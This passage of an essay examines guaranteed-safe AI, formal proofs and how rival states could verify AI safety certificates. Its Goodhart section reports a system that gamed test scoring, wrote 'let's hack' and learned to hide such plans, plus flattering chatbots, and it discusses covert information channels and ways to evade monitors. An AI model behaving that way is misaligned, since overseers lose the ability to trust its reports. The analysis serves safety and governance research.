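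Misinformation looks even harder. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so cannot know whose minds to model. Even the definition is unclear, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

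Dickson concludes that strong guarantees about the physical world are not achievable in the near term. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

### How much of the world has known rules?

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He replied that physics does have a complete set of rules for everyday purposes, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that two established theories, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity, account for everything in ordinary human experience. The theories could fail at energies above about 10^11 electron volts, but a chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts. Engineers also have well-tested models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some scientists have begun to translate such models into Lean.

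Others in the discussion thought this helped less than it seemed to. One argued that somebody who knew only the fundamental laws could not work out how water freezes under high pressure. Scientists rely on measurements to choose their approximations, and they use different ones for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, answered that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out. A verifier also needs a reliable upper limit on the resulting error. Even for the microgrid described earlier, researchers had compared their equations with a simulator but had not proved such a limit.

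Omohundro's best point is that a proof does not have to simulate anything. He gives the example of a weight on a spring. Let m be its mass, x its distance from the resting position, v its velocity, a its acceleration and k the stiffness of the spring. The weight obeys this law:

m × a = −k × x

Its total energy, E, is the energy of its motion plus the energy stored in the spring:

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

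The rate of change of E is v × (ma + kx). The part in brackets is always zero by the law above, so the energy never changes. The energy of motion cannot be negative, so ½kx² cannot exceed E, and the distance x cannot exceed √(2E/k). If k is 200 newtons per metre and E is at most 1 joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting position, however long it swings.

This also answers part of Dickson's complaint about data. The engineer needs to know only that the weight's energy was at most 1 joule, not where the weight started or how fast it was moving.

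The method depends on finding a quantity like E that stays within a known limit. One critic replied that a complex neural network is very unlikely to have such a quantity. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, and said that engineers should instead constrain what these systems can do. His argument therefore applies much better to the machinery around an AI than to the AI itself or the people it affects.

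Omohundro prioritizes infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets, because engineers can design it to be easy to verify. He expects great hardship, and possibly loss of life, while older systems remain open to attack. Those risks explain why proofs would be valuable, but do not show that proofs are feasible for the threats Dickson has in mind.

### Even chip makers still simulate

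Computer chips ought to be an easy case, because their designers decide where every connection goes. A participant who knew the industry pointed out that chip makers usually prove only small parts of a design correct. They test the larger design by simulating it with random inputs. One proof about a division circuit took 7.5 hours of computing time, even after engineers had split the problem into parts.

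Omohundro replied that chip makers' tools mostly search through a circuit's possible states, and the number of states grows very rapidly as the circuit gets larger. The designers already have reasons to believe the whole chip works, and he expected AI to turn those reasons into a formal proof. Another participant added that a proof has to be done only once, and that later proofs can build on it.

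Omohundro was largely right about the pace of progress. In the 2024 debate, he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since proved properties of compiled code on a scale that no human team could have managed. Chip makers may therefore rely less on simulation. But they had difficulty even with objects that people had designed and described completely, and nobody has such a description of a city or a human body.

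### Safe limits instead of exact predictions

Dickson also accused advocates of promising that complex AI systems would never fail. Martinez Suñe rightly replied that the framework includes no such promise, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The warehouse robot's 1% limit is an example. But a 1% limit calculated from a wrong model is no more trustworthy than a limit of zero.

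Ammann addresses the problem of wrong models more directly by arguing that a world model does not have to be exact. It can be what engineers call a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly some things that cannot. For example, a model that only specifies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model needs much less data about the starting point, as the spring shows.

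This is a good answer to the demand for perfect detail, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the model allows everything that can happen. A proof cannot settle that, because it would have to start from another model of the world. Only observation can support the claim, and as the earlier calculation with (1 − e)^n showed, even a tiny error rate can undermine a guarantee over many steps. For this reason, a reader of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a guarantee based on a world model would be much use.

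Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot played well enough to beat most people. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified a limit on the approximation's error, so the robot is evidence that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee.

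Her remedy is a monitor that detects differences between the model and reality and switches to a backup. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist who turned down an offer to co-author the framework paper, commented that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. However, a monitor helps only if it detects the problem in time to act.

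A model can also be too cautious to be useful. A critic of Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes software. Some programs contain unknown security flaws, and if the world model cannot distinguish these programs from safe ones, a cautious verifier has to reject every program. Allowing for more uncertainty does not help, because the model has to contain the knowledge needed to tell safe programs from unsafe ones.

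Ammann's reply therefore works where a crude limit is enough to make that separation, as with the voltage in a power grid. For DNA, whether the reply works depends on which rule the verifier has to enforce.

### Four rules for a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines should provably refuse to make dangerous sequences. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He argued that scientists do not even know what all human DNA does, and that the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

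Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. They had assumed that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and that the machine would provably make nothing else. The two men were discussing different rules, and the rules need very different amounts of knowledge:

| Rule | What a proof requires |
|---|---|
| Never make a sequence on this list | A description of the machine and its software |
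| Make only sequences on this list | The same |
| Never make a virus that can enter human cells | A model of how viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells |
| Never make anything harmful | A model of human biology and of how people might use the product, and a definition of harm |

Suppose the first rule uses a list of banned fragments, each 50 letters long. The software compares every stretch of 50 letters in an order with the list and refuses the order if it finds a match. The specification is that the machine never makes a sequence containing a fragment on the list.

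The proof is by induction, like the one for the sorting function. Before the software has looked at any stretches, it has missed no matches. If it has missed none in the first k stretches and compares the next one correctly, it has missed none in the first k + 1. The proof covers all of the roughly 10^30 possible stretches of 50 letters and uses no biology.

But the proof does not show that the list is adequate. A sequence that differs from a banned one by a single letter may be just as dangerous. The list could include close variants too. Each fragment has 150 variants that differ by one letter and 11,025 that differ by two. If these were added, the proof would still work, but the machine would refuse more harmless orders, and the list would still omit any danger that nobody had foreseen.

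A list of permitted sequences solves that last problem, because the machine refuses any sequence that isn't on it. But a scientist who designs a new protein then has to wait for the board's approval. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof cannot show that the board's judgement is right.

Ammann proposes something close to the third rule. A verifier would model how each protein encoded by a virus's genes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no viral protein could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect a person. This avoids simulating a whole body, which Dickson had thought necessary.

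This is demanding because there are so many comparisons. A virus with 10 proteins and human cells with 5,000 kinds of surface protein would give 50,000 pairs. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly clearing each pair, the chance that it wrongly clears at least one could be as high as 5%. Lowering that overall chance to one in a million would require a limit of one in 50 billion for each pair. Checking pairs separately can also miss combinations. HIV, for example, normally uses two different human proteins to enter a cell, so the verifier might have to reject any virus that binds to even one.

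Ammann admits that the rule would exclude some useful gene therapies and that the full plan is too hard for current technology. The rule also would not cover toxins or crop diseases. Still, it falls between a fixed list and a complete theory of harm, and biologists could make progress on it without understanding everything about the human body.

Hatfield-Dodds is right about the fourth rule, but his objection does not apply to the first two. It does apply to part of the original framework paper, which suggested proving that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence stays below a set limit. To calculate that risk, someone would need to know what the sequence does and what people would do with it.

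### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that works well for observation tends to stop working when people make it a target. This suggests that even if somebody wrote a broad definition of harm, it would become less reliable once an AI had to satisfy it.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots that developers trained to give answers users approve of, and that learned to flatter users' opinions. It also describes a system that, during training, looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained the system to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them.

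A specification in a guaranteed-safe system faces the same pressure. Suppose an AI considers a million plans, 10,000 of which would cause serious harm, and the specification rules out 99.9% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful plans pass, along with 990,000 harmless ones. If the AI chose among these at random, the chance of harm would be about 1 in 99,000. But it will choose the plan that does its task best. If the ten harmful plans work well because they take shortcuts that no one thought to forbid, the AI will almost certainly choose one of them.

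In this example the verifier makes no mistakes, so every plan that passes has a valid proof. Capping the safety score, as the framework does, removes any reward for exceeding the required level of safety, but the AI still has a reason to find the most effective plan among those that pass.

The AI could choose at random from all the plans that are good enough. This would weaken the effect but reduce performance somewhat, and the specification would still have gaps.

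### What is written and what is meant

Research on ordinary software shows how easily a gap arises between what a user means and what a program does, which Lahiri (2026) calls the "intent gap" in *Intent Formalization*. Suppose someone asks an AI to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice. A proof that the program does the first does not help a user who meant the second.

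Specialists also make mistakes when they write specifications. In one case, a program had to find the items that two lists have in common. An AI wrote a formal specification with two conditions, and expert reviewers rated it "strong":

- Every item in the result is in both lists.
- No item appears in the result twice.

A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy both conditions. The specification should have required an item to be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists. In the formal language, the correction replaces a single arrow with a double arrow.

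Lahiri found the mistake with an automated method that starts from correct answers. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. The software checks whether the specification accepts this answer. It then changes the answer slightly, for instance to 2 alone, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version. The faulty specification accepts both. In the full evaluation, this method found five errors that human labellers had missed.

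AI can also ask users what they want. A system called TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged to be right or wrong rose from 40% to 84%. The language models in this research are several generations old, and more capable models wrote better specifications, so current systems should do better.

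Yet these methods depend on a user who knows the right answer. Lahiri emphasises that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. There may be no correct answers to start from if a harm has never happened, and there is no single user when the harm is to a whole society. Song and colleagues describe disagreement about how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable, and suggest borrowing procedures such as voting to manage it.

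Errors in a treaty's specification could also be deliberate, because a government that helped draft it could leave a gap it planned to exploit. An error as small as a one-way arrow in place of a two-way arrow would be easy to overlook in a long document, and every proof checker would accept certificates based on the flawed specification.

### Is it enough to list what must not happen?

Ammann replies, as Dalrymple did, that a specification does not have to express everything people value. It can list the states a system must avoid, while a separate goal describes the task. Both would also use AI tools to look for gaps in the list.

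Such a list works when people can describe the dangerous states using things they can measure, such as voltages or positions. Writing one is much harder when the harm occurs in somebody else's system. One participant in the debate with Omohundro explained that engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database on the internet, they would need to know about every system the program might contact, including bugs that the owners have not discovered.

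Harm to people's minds is even harder to specify. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. One partial answer in her essay is to limit how much information the AI can convey. Suppose the AI must solve a problem and prove that its solution is the only one. It can either give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If there were 1,023 valid solutions, the AI would have 1,024 options, and its choice could carry a hidden message of 10 bits.

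Another commenter suggested extending this to a limit on the total number of bits an AI may send to people, but added that nobody knows a safe number. An AI could send information in other ways, such as by taking longer over some answers. A limit this tight would rule out most of what people use frontier systems for, including conversation, advice and writing.

Ammann considers the guaranteed-safe approach unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids, supply chains and some research processes. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to such areas when they argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of frontier AI when they argue that it is important.

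That criticism is largely justified. The best answer is that developers could confine a frontier system and use it only to produce outputs that a verifier can check, such as a controller for a power grid. They could also use verified software to protect infrastructure from other AI systems. Both would reduce the danger from frontier AI, but neither would certify the frontier systems that people talk to and use as agents.

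### Does it help to make assumptions explicit?

Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world. Ammann argues that guaranteed-safe designs do not clearly need more assumptions than other methods, or more doubtful ones, and that they have the advantage of writing their assumptions down. Developers who train a chatbot to follow written principles cannot say exactly how those principles affect its behaviour, whereas a world model is a document that other people can inspect and correct.

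Hatfield-Dodds is not persuaded. He says that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer now has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats matter and why they would or would not cause harm. (He also doubts that verified systems could compete with machine learning.)

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because a world model can give two governments that disagree about an AI system's safety something specific to argue about. One of them can question an assumption, such as how quickly operators respond to an alarm, propose a different number and check whether the proof still holds. A safety argument in ordinary prose also states assumptions, but nobody can recalculate its conclusion so mechanically.

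The benefit of making assumptions explicit shrinks as the model grows. A few equations for a microgrid are easy to inspect, while a model of an economy might have millions of lines, many of them written by AI. An assumption in such a model would be explicit only in the sense that someone could find it. Writing an assumption down also doesn't make it true, and a government could agree to every line and still overlook something the model leaves out.

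### What researchers agreed in 2025, and what has changed

The *Singapore Consensus* is a useful guide to how much of this was common ground. It grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tegmark, Bengio and two researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing helped plan the conference, and Dalrymple contributed to the document, so it was not the work of people hostile to guaranteed-safe AI.

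Song and colleagues nevertheless concluded that formal and quantitative methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though they thought further work might change this. They described world models with formal guarantees as difficult to construct, and listed finding loopholes in specifications as an open research problem. They saw a role for proofs about code that AI writes, the software around an AI, and measures to contain it. Researchers from both China and the United States contributed to this assessment, which matters for a treaty.

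Proofs about AI-written code have since become far easier to produce, but progress on world models and specifications has been slower. Researchers in 2026 still consider the problem of learning a world model that a verifier can trust unsolved, and Lahiri calls checking specifications the central bottleneck even for ordinary programs.

Dickson had predicted this pattern. He expected AI to help find proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help model the world. Part of his reasoning now looks weak, because he assumed that general AI would at first be no better than a human expert, and AI systems have already proved theorems that no expert had proved. They may become equally good at building models. But a model of human biology also needs measurements of cells and bodies that nobody has made yet, and those take laboratory work as well as reasoning.

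## How could one state check another state's certificate?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that proof certificates could help rivals reach agreements because the certificates require only minimal trust between them. They compare this with nuclear treaties. Countries could ratify several of those treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not using nuclear activities for military purposes.

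The nuclear record also shows how much else verification involves. Harack, Trager and colleagues, many of them at Oxford, draw lessons from it in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, states verified nuclear arms agreements from a distance, with satellites and other intelligence. The treaty added inspectors and needed new equipment to show the United States that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied. Work on that equipment began years before the two sides signed. The verification protocol of the next big treaty, START, ran to 500 pages.

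Harack and colleagues also offer a pessimistic reading of this history, in which no agreement has ever significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. If that reading is right, states might refuse to sign a treaty limiting AI even if perfect certificates made one possible.

### A certificate for a shared power grid

Suppose two rival states share an electricity grid, as Russia and the Baltic states did until 2025. One of them, the host, wants an AI system to control its half of the grid. The other, the inspecting state, fears that a fault would black out both countries. The system is a neural network behind a gatekeeper, like a much larger version of the microgrid controller. The two states could certify it in seven steps:

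1. They agree on a logic, and each writes a proof checker for it.
2. They agree on a specification, including the highest acceptable risk.
3. They agree on a world model of the grid.
4. The host declares the system and supplies its cryptographic fingerprint and a proof certificate.
5. The inspecting state runs its own checker on the certificate.
6. Attestation shows that the computers controlling the grid are running the system with that fingerprint.
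7. If the system or the grid changes, the certificate lapses until the host supplies a new one.

In a reciprocal treaty, each state would be the host for its own systems and the inspector of the other's, and any step of an inspection can go wrong.

### Agreeing on what counts as a proof

If the axioms of the agreed logic contradict each other, every statement can be proved from them, including "this system is safe". A cheating state could introduce such a contradiction by hiding one harmless-looking extra axiom among millions of lines. The treaty should therefore list the permitted axioms, and the checkers should reject any certificate that uses an axiom not on the list.

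Before the host starts work on the proof, the two states should also write down the exact statement it has to prove. The checker can then compare the last line of the proof with that statement, symbol by symbol. Otherwise the host could redefine "blackout" somewhere in the certificate and prove something much weaker.

The checkers may also have bugs, like those that let Lean accept false proofs. The inspecting state can make such bugs harder to exploit by keeping one of its checkers secret, because the host cannot easily tailor a false proof to a program it has never seen. If the checkers disagree, the certificate has to wait until engineers find out which is wrong. If somebody discovers a bug years later, both states can run the corrected program on all the old certificates, which is much easier than repeating years of tests.

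### Agreeing on the specification

A specification can look meaningful but guarantee nothing. Suppose it requires the grid's frequency to stay between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz whenever the controller is in automatic mode. A controller that never enters automatic mode meets this requirement whatever happens to the grid, so the host can supply a valid proof.

A specification can also favour one side. If it requires the controller to react within three milliseconds, the host's equipment might manage this easily while the inspecting state's cannot. The inspecting state would then have to switch off its own AI system when it was inspected in turn.

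Each government can test a draft against events it should rule out, such as recorded blackouts. Lahiri used a similar method to find mistakes in program specifications. Such tests would expose the empty requirement above, but they find only the gaps that somebody thinks to test for. The governments would have to negotiate the risk limit, perhaps with the help of Dalrymple's bargaining solver.

In one respect, a specification is easier to agree on than a set of tests. Harack and colleagues want the inspecting side to keep some of its test content secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a system to pass. The host then has to worry about what the secret tests are for. A specification can be public because the proof has to cover every case the world model allows, so knowing it in advance helps the host cheat only if the specification has a gap.

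### Agreeing on the world model

Suppose the host proves that its system will prevent a blackout unless both of the grid's main transmission lines fail on the same day. The treaty allows a blackout risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per year, so whether the proof shows compliance depends on how often both lines fail on the same day.

The host's engineers estimate that each line fails once in ten years, or a 1 in 3,650 chance on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both lines fail on the same day is 1 in 3,650², or about 1 in 13 million. Over a year, the chance is roughly 1 in 36,500, well within the limit.

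The inspecting state's engineers think each line fails once a year. The same calculation then gives 365 × (1/365)², or 1 in 365, and the system does not pass. Both calculations are correct, and a proof checker would accept both. Both also assume that the lines fail independently, which may be false, because one storm or saboteur could bring down both lines.

Maintenance records could show which estimate is better, but the host holds them, and they would also show a rival where the grid is weakest. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that a state can become less safe by revealing the information that demonstrates its compliance. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime.

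If neither side gives way, they can put both estimates into the world model and require the certificate to hold under each. This favours caution, and the host may have to build a third line to pass. But it lets the inspecting state block any system by insisting on absurd estimates, so the treaty would need to specify how much evidence an estimate requires before it enters the model.

### What the fingerprint covers

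The host identifies its system by running the system's files through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the network changes the fingerprint completely, and if the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents of the files, so the host can publish it and keep the system secret.

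Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They expect states will have to replace some cryptographic methods as quantum computers develop. A long-lasting treaty would need a procedure for replacing them.

The fingerprint has to include whatever the proof is about. If the proof is about the network itself, the fingerprint has to include every weight, and the host needs a new certificate each time it retrains the network. In a gatekeeper design, the proof is instead about the gatekeeper, the backup controller and the software that isolates them from the network. This makes gatekeeper designs much more practical for a treaty, because the host can retrain the network every night without a new certificate.

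Such a certificate covers only the network and gatekeeper together. The host could copy the network to another computer and run it there without the gatekeeper. An inspector can find the empty space left when somebody removes a warhead from a declared missile, but copying a file leaves no such trace.

Ammann points out that a party who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. The inspecting state can establish this by computing the fingerprint of the files that the proof describes, but to do so it needs the files themselves, which may be among the host's most valuable secrets.

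### Proofs that reveal nothing else

With a zero-knowledge proof, the host can show that it has a valid certificate for the files behind a fingerprint without revealing the certificate or the files. To see how this is possible, suppose the host knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour, and wants to convince the inspecting state of this without revealing the colouring.

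1. The host swaps the three colours at random, for example by making every red region blue and every blue region red. It then puts each region's colour in a sealed envelope.
2. The inspecting state picks one border.
3. The host opens the envelopes of the two regions on either side.
4. If the colours match, the host has cheated. If they differ, the two sides start again with a new random swap and new envelopes.

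In each round, the inspecting state sees two different colours in a random arrangement, so it learns nothing about the rest of the map. If the host has no valid colouring, at least one border must be wrong in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the host then has at most a 0.99 chance of escaping detection in each round. Over 2,000 rounds, that chance falls to at most 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion.

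In software, fingerprints replace the envelopes. The host adds a random number to each colour before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can identify the colour by trying all three.

Mathematicians have shown how to translate any claim with a quickly checkable proof into a map of this kind. An example is the claim "I have files with this fingerprint, and a certificate about them that the agreed checker accepts". The map for that claim would be enormous, so practical systems use more efficient translations.

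### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

Most of the work on AI instead proves that a particular network produced a particular output, which would let the inspecting state confirm that the host had not substituted another network. These proofs take a lot of computation, though the amount is falling.

*DiFR* (2025) reports that one general-purpose method took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove that a single text fragment came from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A specialised system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds (13 minutes) for each pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At zkLLM's rate, proving a 2,000-fragment answer one fragment at a time would take about 18 days.

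*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on the smaller model and proposed a spot check that takes milliseconds. The host takes a fingerprint of every intermediate value in the network's calculation. It then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network, so the other side can check that they are consistent. Each check reveals a few weights and can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

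Another approach is to produce a separate proof for each part of the network. *NanoZK* (2026) does this with proofs smaller than 4 kilobytes each. Its experiments covered parts up to 768 units wide, far narrower than those of a frontier system. Proofs for the attention mechanism, which relates text fragments to each other, took longer to produce as the width increased.

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) applied zero-knowledge proofs to training. Its certificate concerns the outcome of training and requires a single pass through the finished model, so the computation needed does not increase with the length of training. It handled models with about 100 times as many weights as the largest in earlier work of this kind, but the benchmark used artificial numbers as inputs.

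| Method | What it proves | Time to produce | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI* | A 7-billion-weight model produced an output | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 183 kilobytes |
| Spot check in *Towards Verifiable AI* | One path through the calculation is correct | About 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds | 3.4 megabytes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The outcome of training | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second | 17 to 20 megabytes |

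None of these proofs shows that a model is safe, because a dangerous network can also calculate its outputs correctly. Certification requires a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted a safety certificate. Ammann writes that existing methods need further work before they suit a problem of this size and structure.

The host would need only one such proof per certificate, not one per output, so it could tolerate a computation that takes days. A bigger drawback is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the system's code from inspectors, who might otherwise notice a danger that the specification leaves out.

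### Models that prove their own answers

The inspecting state would not need to know anything about the network if the network proved each of its answers correct. Shafi Goldwasser helped to invent the theory that makes this possible, in which a powerful but untrusted party convinces a weaker one that a claim is true by answering a series of questions. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to act as the untrusted party.

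People write the checking program by hand for one kind of problem, and they prove that it has a property called soundness:

for every question and every wrong answer, probability that the program accepts ≤ s

The checking program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, where s is a small number. This limit applies to any model, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the program works. A model is "β-self-proving" if the program accepts its answers with probability at least β, averaged over a specified range of questions. Such a model answers those questions correctly at least β − s of the time.

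Soundness is the stronger guarantee because it protects the user on every question, even if the model's developer is hostile. The value of β describes only how often the model is useful, and it can fall if the questions change.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the largest whole number that divides both. To prove this, the model supplies two more numbers, −1 and 3, and the checking program confirms two facts:

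- 6 divides both 84 and 30.
- (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The second fact rules out a larger divisor, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6. If a model wrongly answers 3, no proof can succeed and s is zero, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

The researchers used a small network of 6.3 million weights and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. With ordinary training, the network gave the right answer for 99.8% of pairs but no proofs. They then tried three ways of teaching it to prove its answers:

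| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by rewards whenever the checking program accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The remaining 4% in the best case are a nuisance but not a danger, because the program rejects them and the user can ask again. Developers have since widely begun rewarding models when a program accepts their work, including in medical reasoning and robotics.

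On a power grid, the network would have to attach a proof to every control plan, and the gatekeeper would carry out only plans with valid proofs. The host could then keep the network secret and replace it at any time. The inspecting state would only need to examine the checking program and make sure that no plan could bypass it.

The approach has two main limits. Each model in the study could prove answers to only one kind of problem, and Amit and colleagues leave a general-purpose version to future work. The approach also requires a mathematical definition of a correct answer. In theory, it could still cover a huge range of problems, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But the two states would have to agree on a specification and a world model before "Will this plan cause harm?" had a mathematically defined answer.

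### Showing which system is running

A valid certificate is worthless if the host certifies one system and runs another. Attestation addresses this with a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer stores inside a chip. Anyone can use a matching public key to recognise messages that the chip has signed. The exchange works as follows:

1. When the computer starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
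2. The inspecting state sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint with its private key.
4. The inspecting state checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one on the certificate.

The random number stops the host from replaying an old reply. If the inspecting state sends a new one every few seconds, the host has little time to tamper with the machine unnoticed. However, AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is weak evidence of cheating.

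A host that extracts the private key from its own chip can make any computer give the right replies. The host may even have manufactured the chip with a hidden flaw. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image all of them without destroying the chip. Destroying a sample of chips to inspect them would not show that the rest are sound, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. The United States and China would therefore have little reason to trust attestation from chips made by the other's companies, such as Huawei and NVIDIA.

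Even a chip that reports accurately can show only that it is running the certified system, not that this system controls the grid. The host could run the certified system on one computer while another sent the commands. Inspectors would have to trace the cables, then use seals, cameras and other sensors to detect later changes.

Harack and colleagues think such inspections are feasible. An inspector walking through a data centre sees its layout, equipment and connections, which are less sensitive than what inspectors saw at missile bases. Inspecting millions of AI chips repeatedly would take too many people, so they propose a thorough inspection at the start, followed by random visits and checks after repairs.

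They also suggest monitoring the network cables instead of relying on the AI chips. A monitoring device can use older, simpler chips that both states can examine or build together. It would fingerprint all the data that passes through and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. They estimate that such equipment might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread.

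Researchers have since pursued this idea. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one of the main difficulties, which is that the two sides may have no processor they both trust to take the fingerprints.

### Confidential computing and a neutral data centre

Confidential computing builds on attestation. The chip encrypts the data it processes, so that even the computer's owner cannot read them, and attests which program is processing them. The two states could review a proof checker together and load it onto such a chip. The host would add its secret files and the certificate, and the chip would output only whether the checker accepted the certificate.

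Confidential computing is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. NVIDIA already sells chips with the feature, and it advertises that its Blackwell generation runs at speeds similar to those of unencrypted computing, even in large clusters. But the security depends on the chip. NVIDIA did not intend the version in its earlier Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Secrets can also leak in other ways, for example to someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the two states to trust the host's hardware, so they have to choose between speed and independence from the chip maker.

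Where the check takes place also matters. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states would build, inspect and guard together. For the power grid, it could work like this:

1. Monitoring devices at the host's control centre take fingerprints of all data going in and out, and send them to the inspecting state.
2. The host later delivers the data and its secret files to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
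3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier fingerprints.
4. They run the proof checker on the files, and test whether the recorded commands came from the certified system.
5. Both states receive the results, and the centre deletes everything else.

The host could encrypt the data with two keys, one from each state, so that neither state could read the data alone. The delay between operation and inspection would also give the host some control over timing, which may matter to a military user.

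The neutral centre can apply only rules that software can check, so nobody can ask it for a general opinion on whether a system seems dangerous. The arrangement also works poorly for AI systems that use the internet, because information can pass in and out through outside websites and tools. That excludes many current uses of frontier systems, although a power-grid controller could do without the internet.

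### Systems that nobody declared

The host might follow every step faithfully and still run a second, uncertified system at a site that inspectors never visit. Opening its control centre to inspectors would not rule this out. Proving that no second system exists is much harder than showing them the certified one, because the host cannot open every building in the country.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this problem. States can start from declarations, which give inspectors specific claims to test. They can look for omissions using satellites, intelligence and data on electricity use, since large data centres need a lot of power. They can also track a scarce input that every large AI system needs, and advanced chips are the best candidate.

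Suppose the host has acquired a million advanced chips, and inspectors have accounted for 980,000. Unless the host makes chips in secret, at most 20,000 are missing. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips for three months, the missing chips would need 15 months to do it, which gives the inspecting state time to find them. But if better training methods cut the necessary computation to a fifth, 20,000 chips could finish in three months. Running a copy of an already trained system takes far fewer chips.

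In 2025, chip production was concentrated enough to make secret manufacture difficult. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominated production of the chips themselves. But Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can split training between many small sites with little loss. Both would make hidden systems harder to find.

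*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses agreements that set a threshold for computing power and require verification of everything above it. It considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations. That gap could be important because, according to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

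Export controls may provide a trial run for some of these methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates as highly effective a check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. The check can detect that a chip has moved but cannot recover it. It needs no intrusive access, and engineers could build it with existing technology, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export rules.

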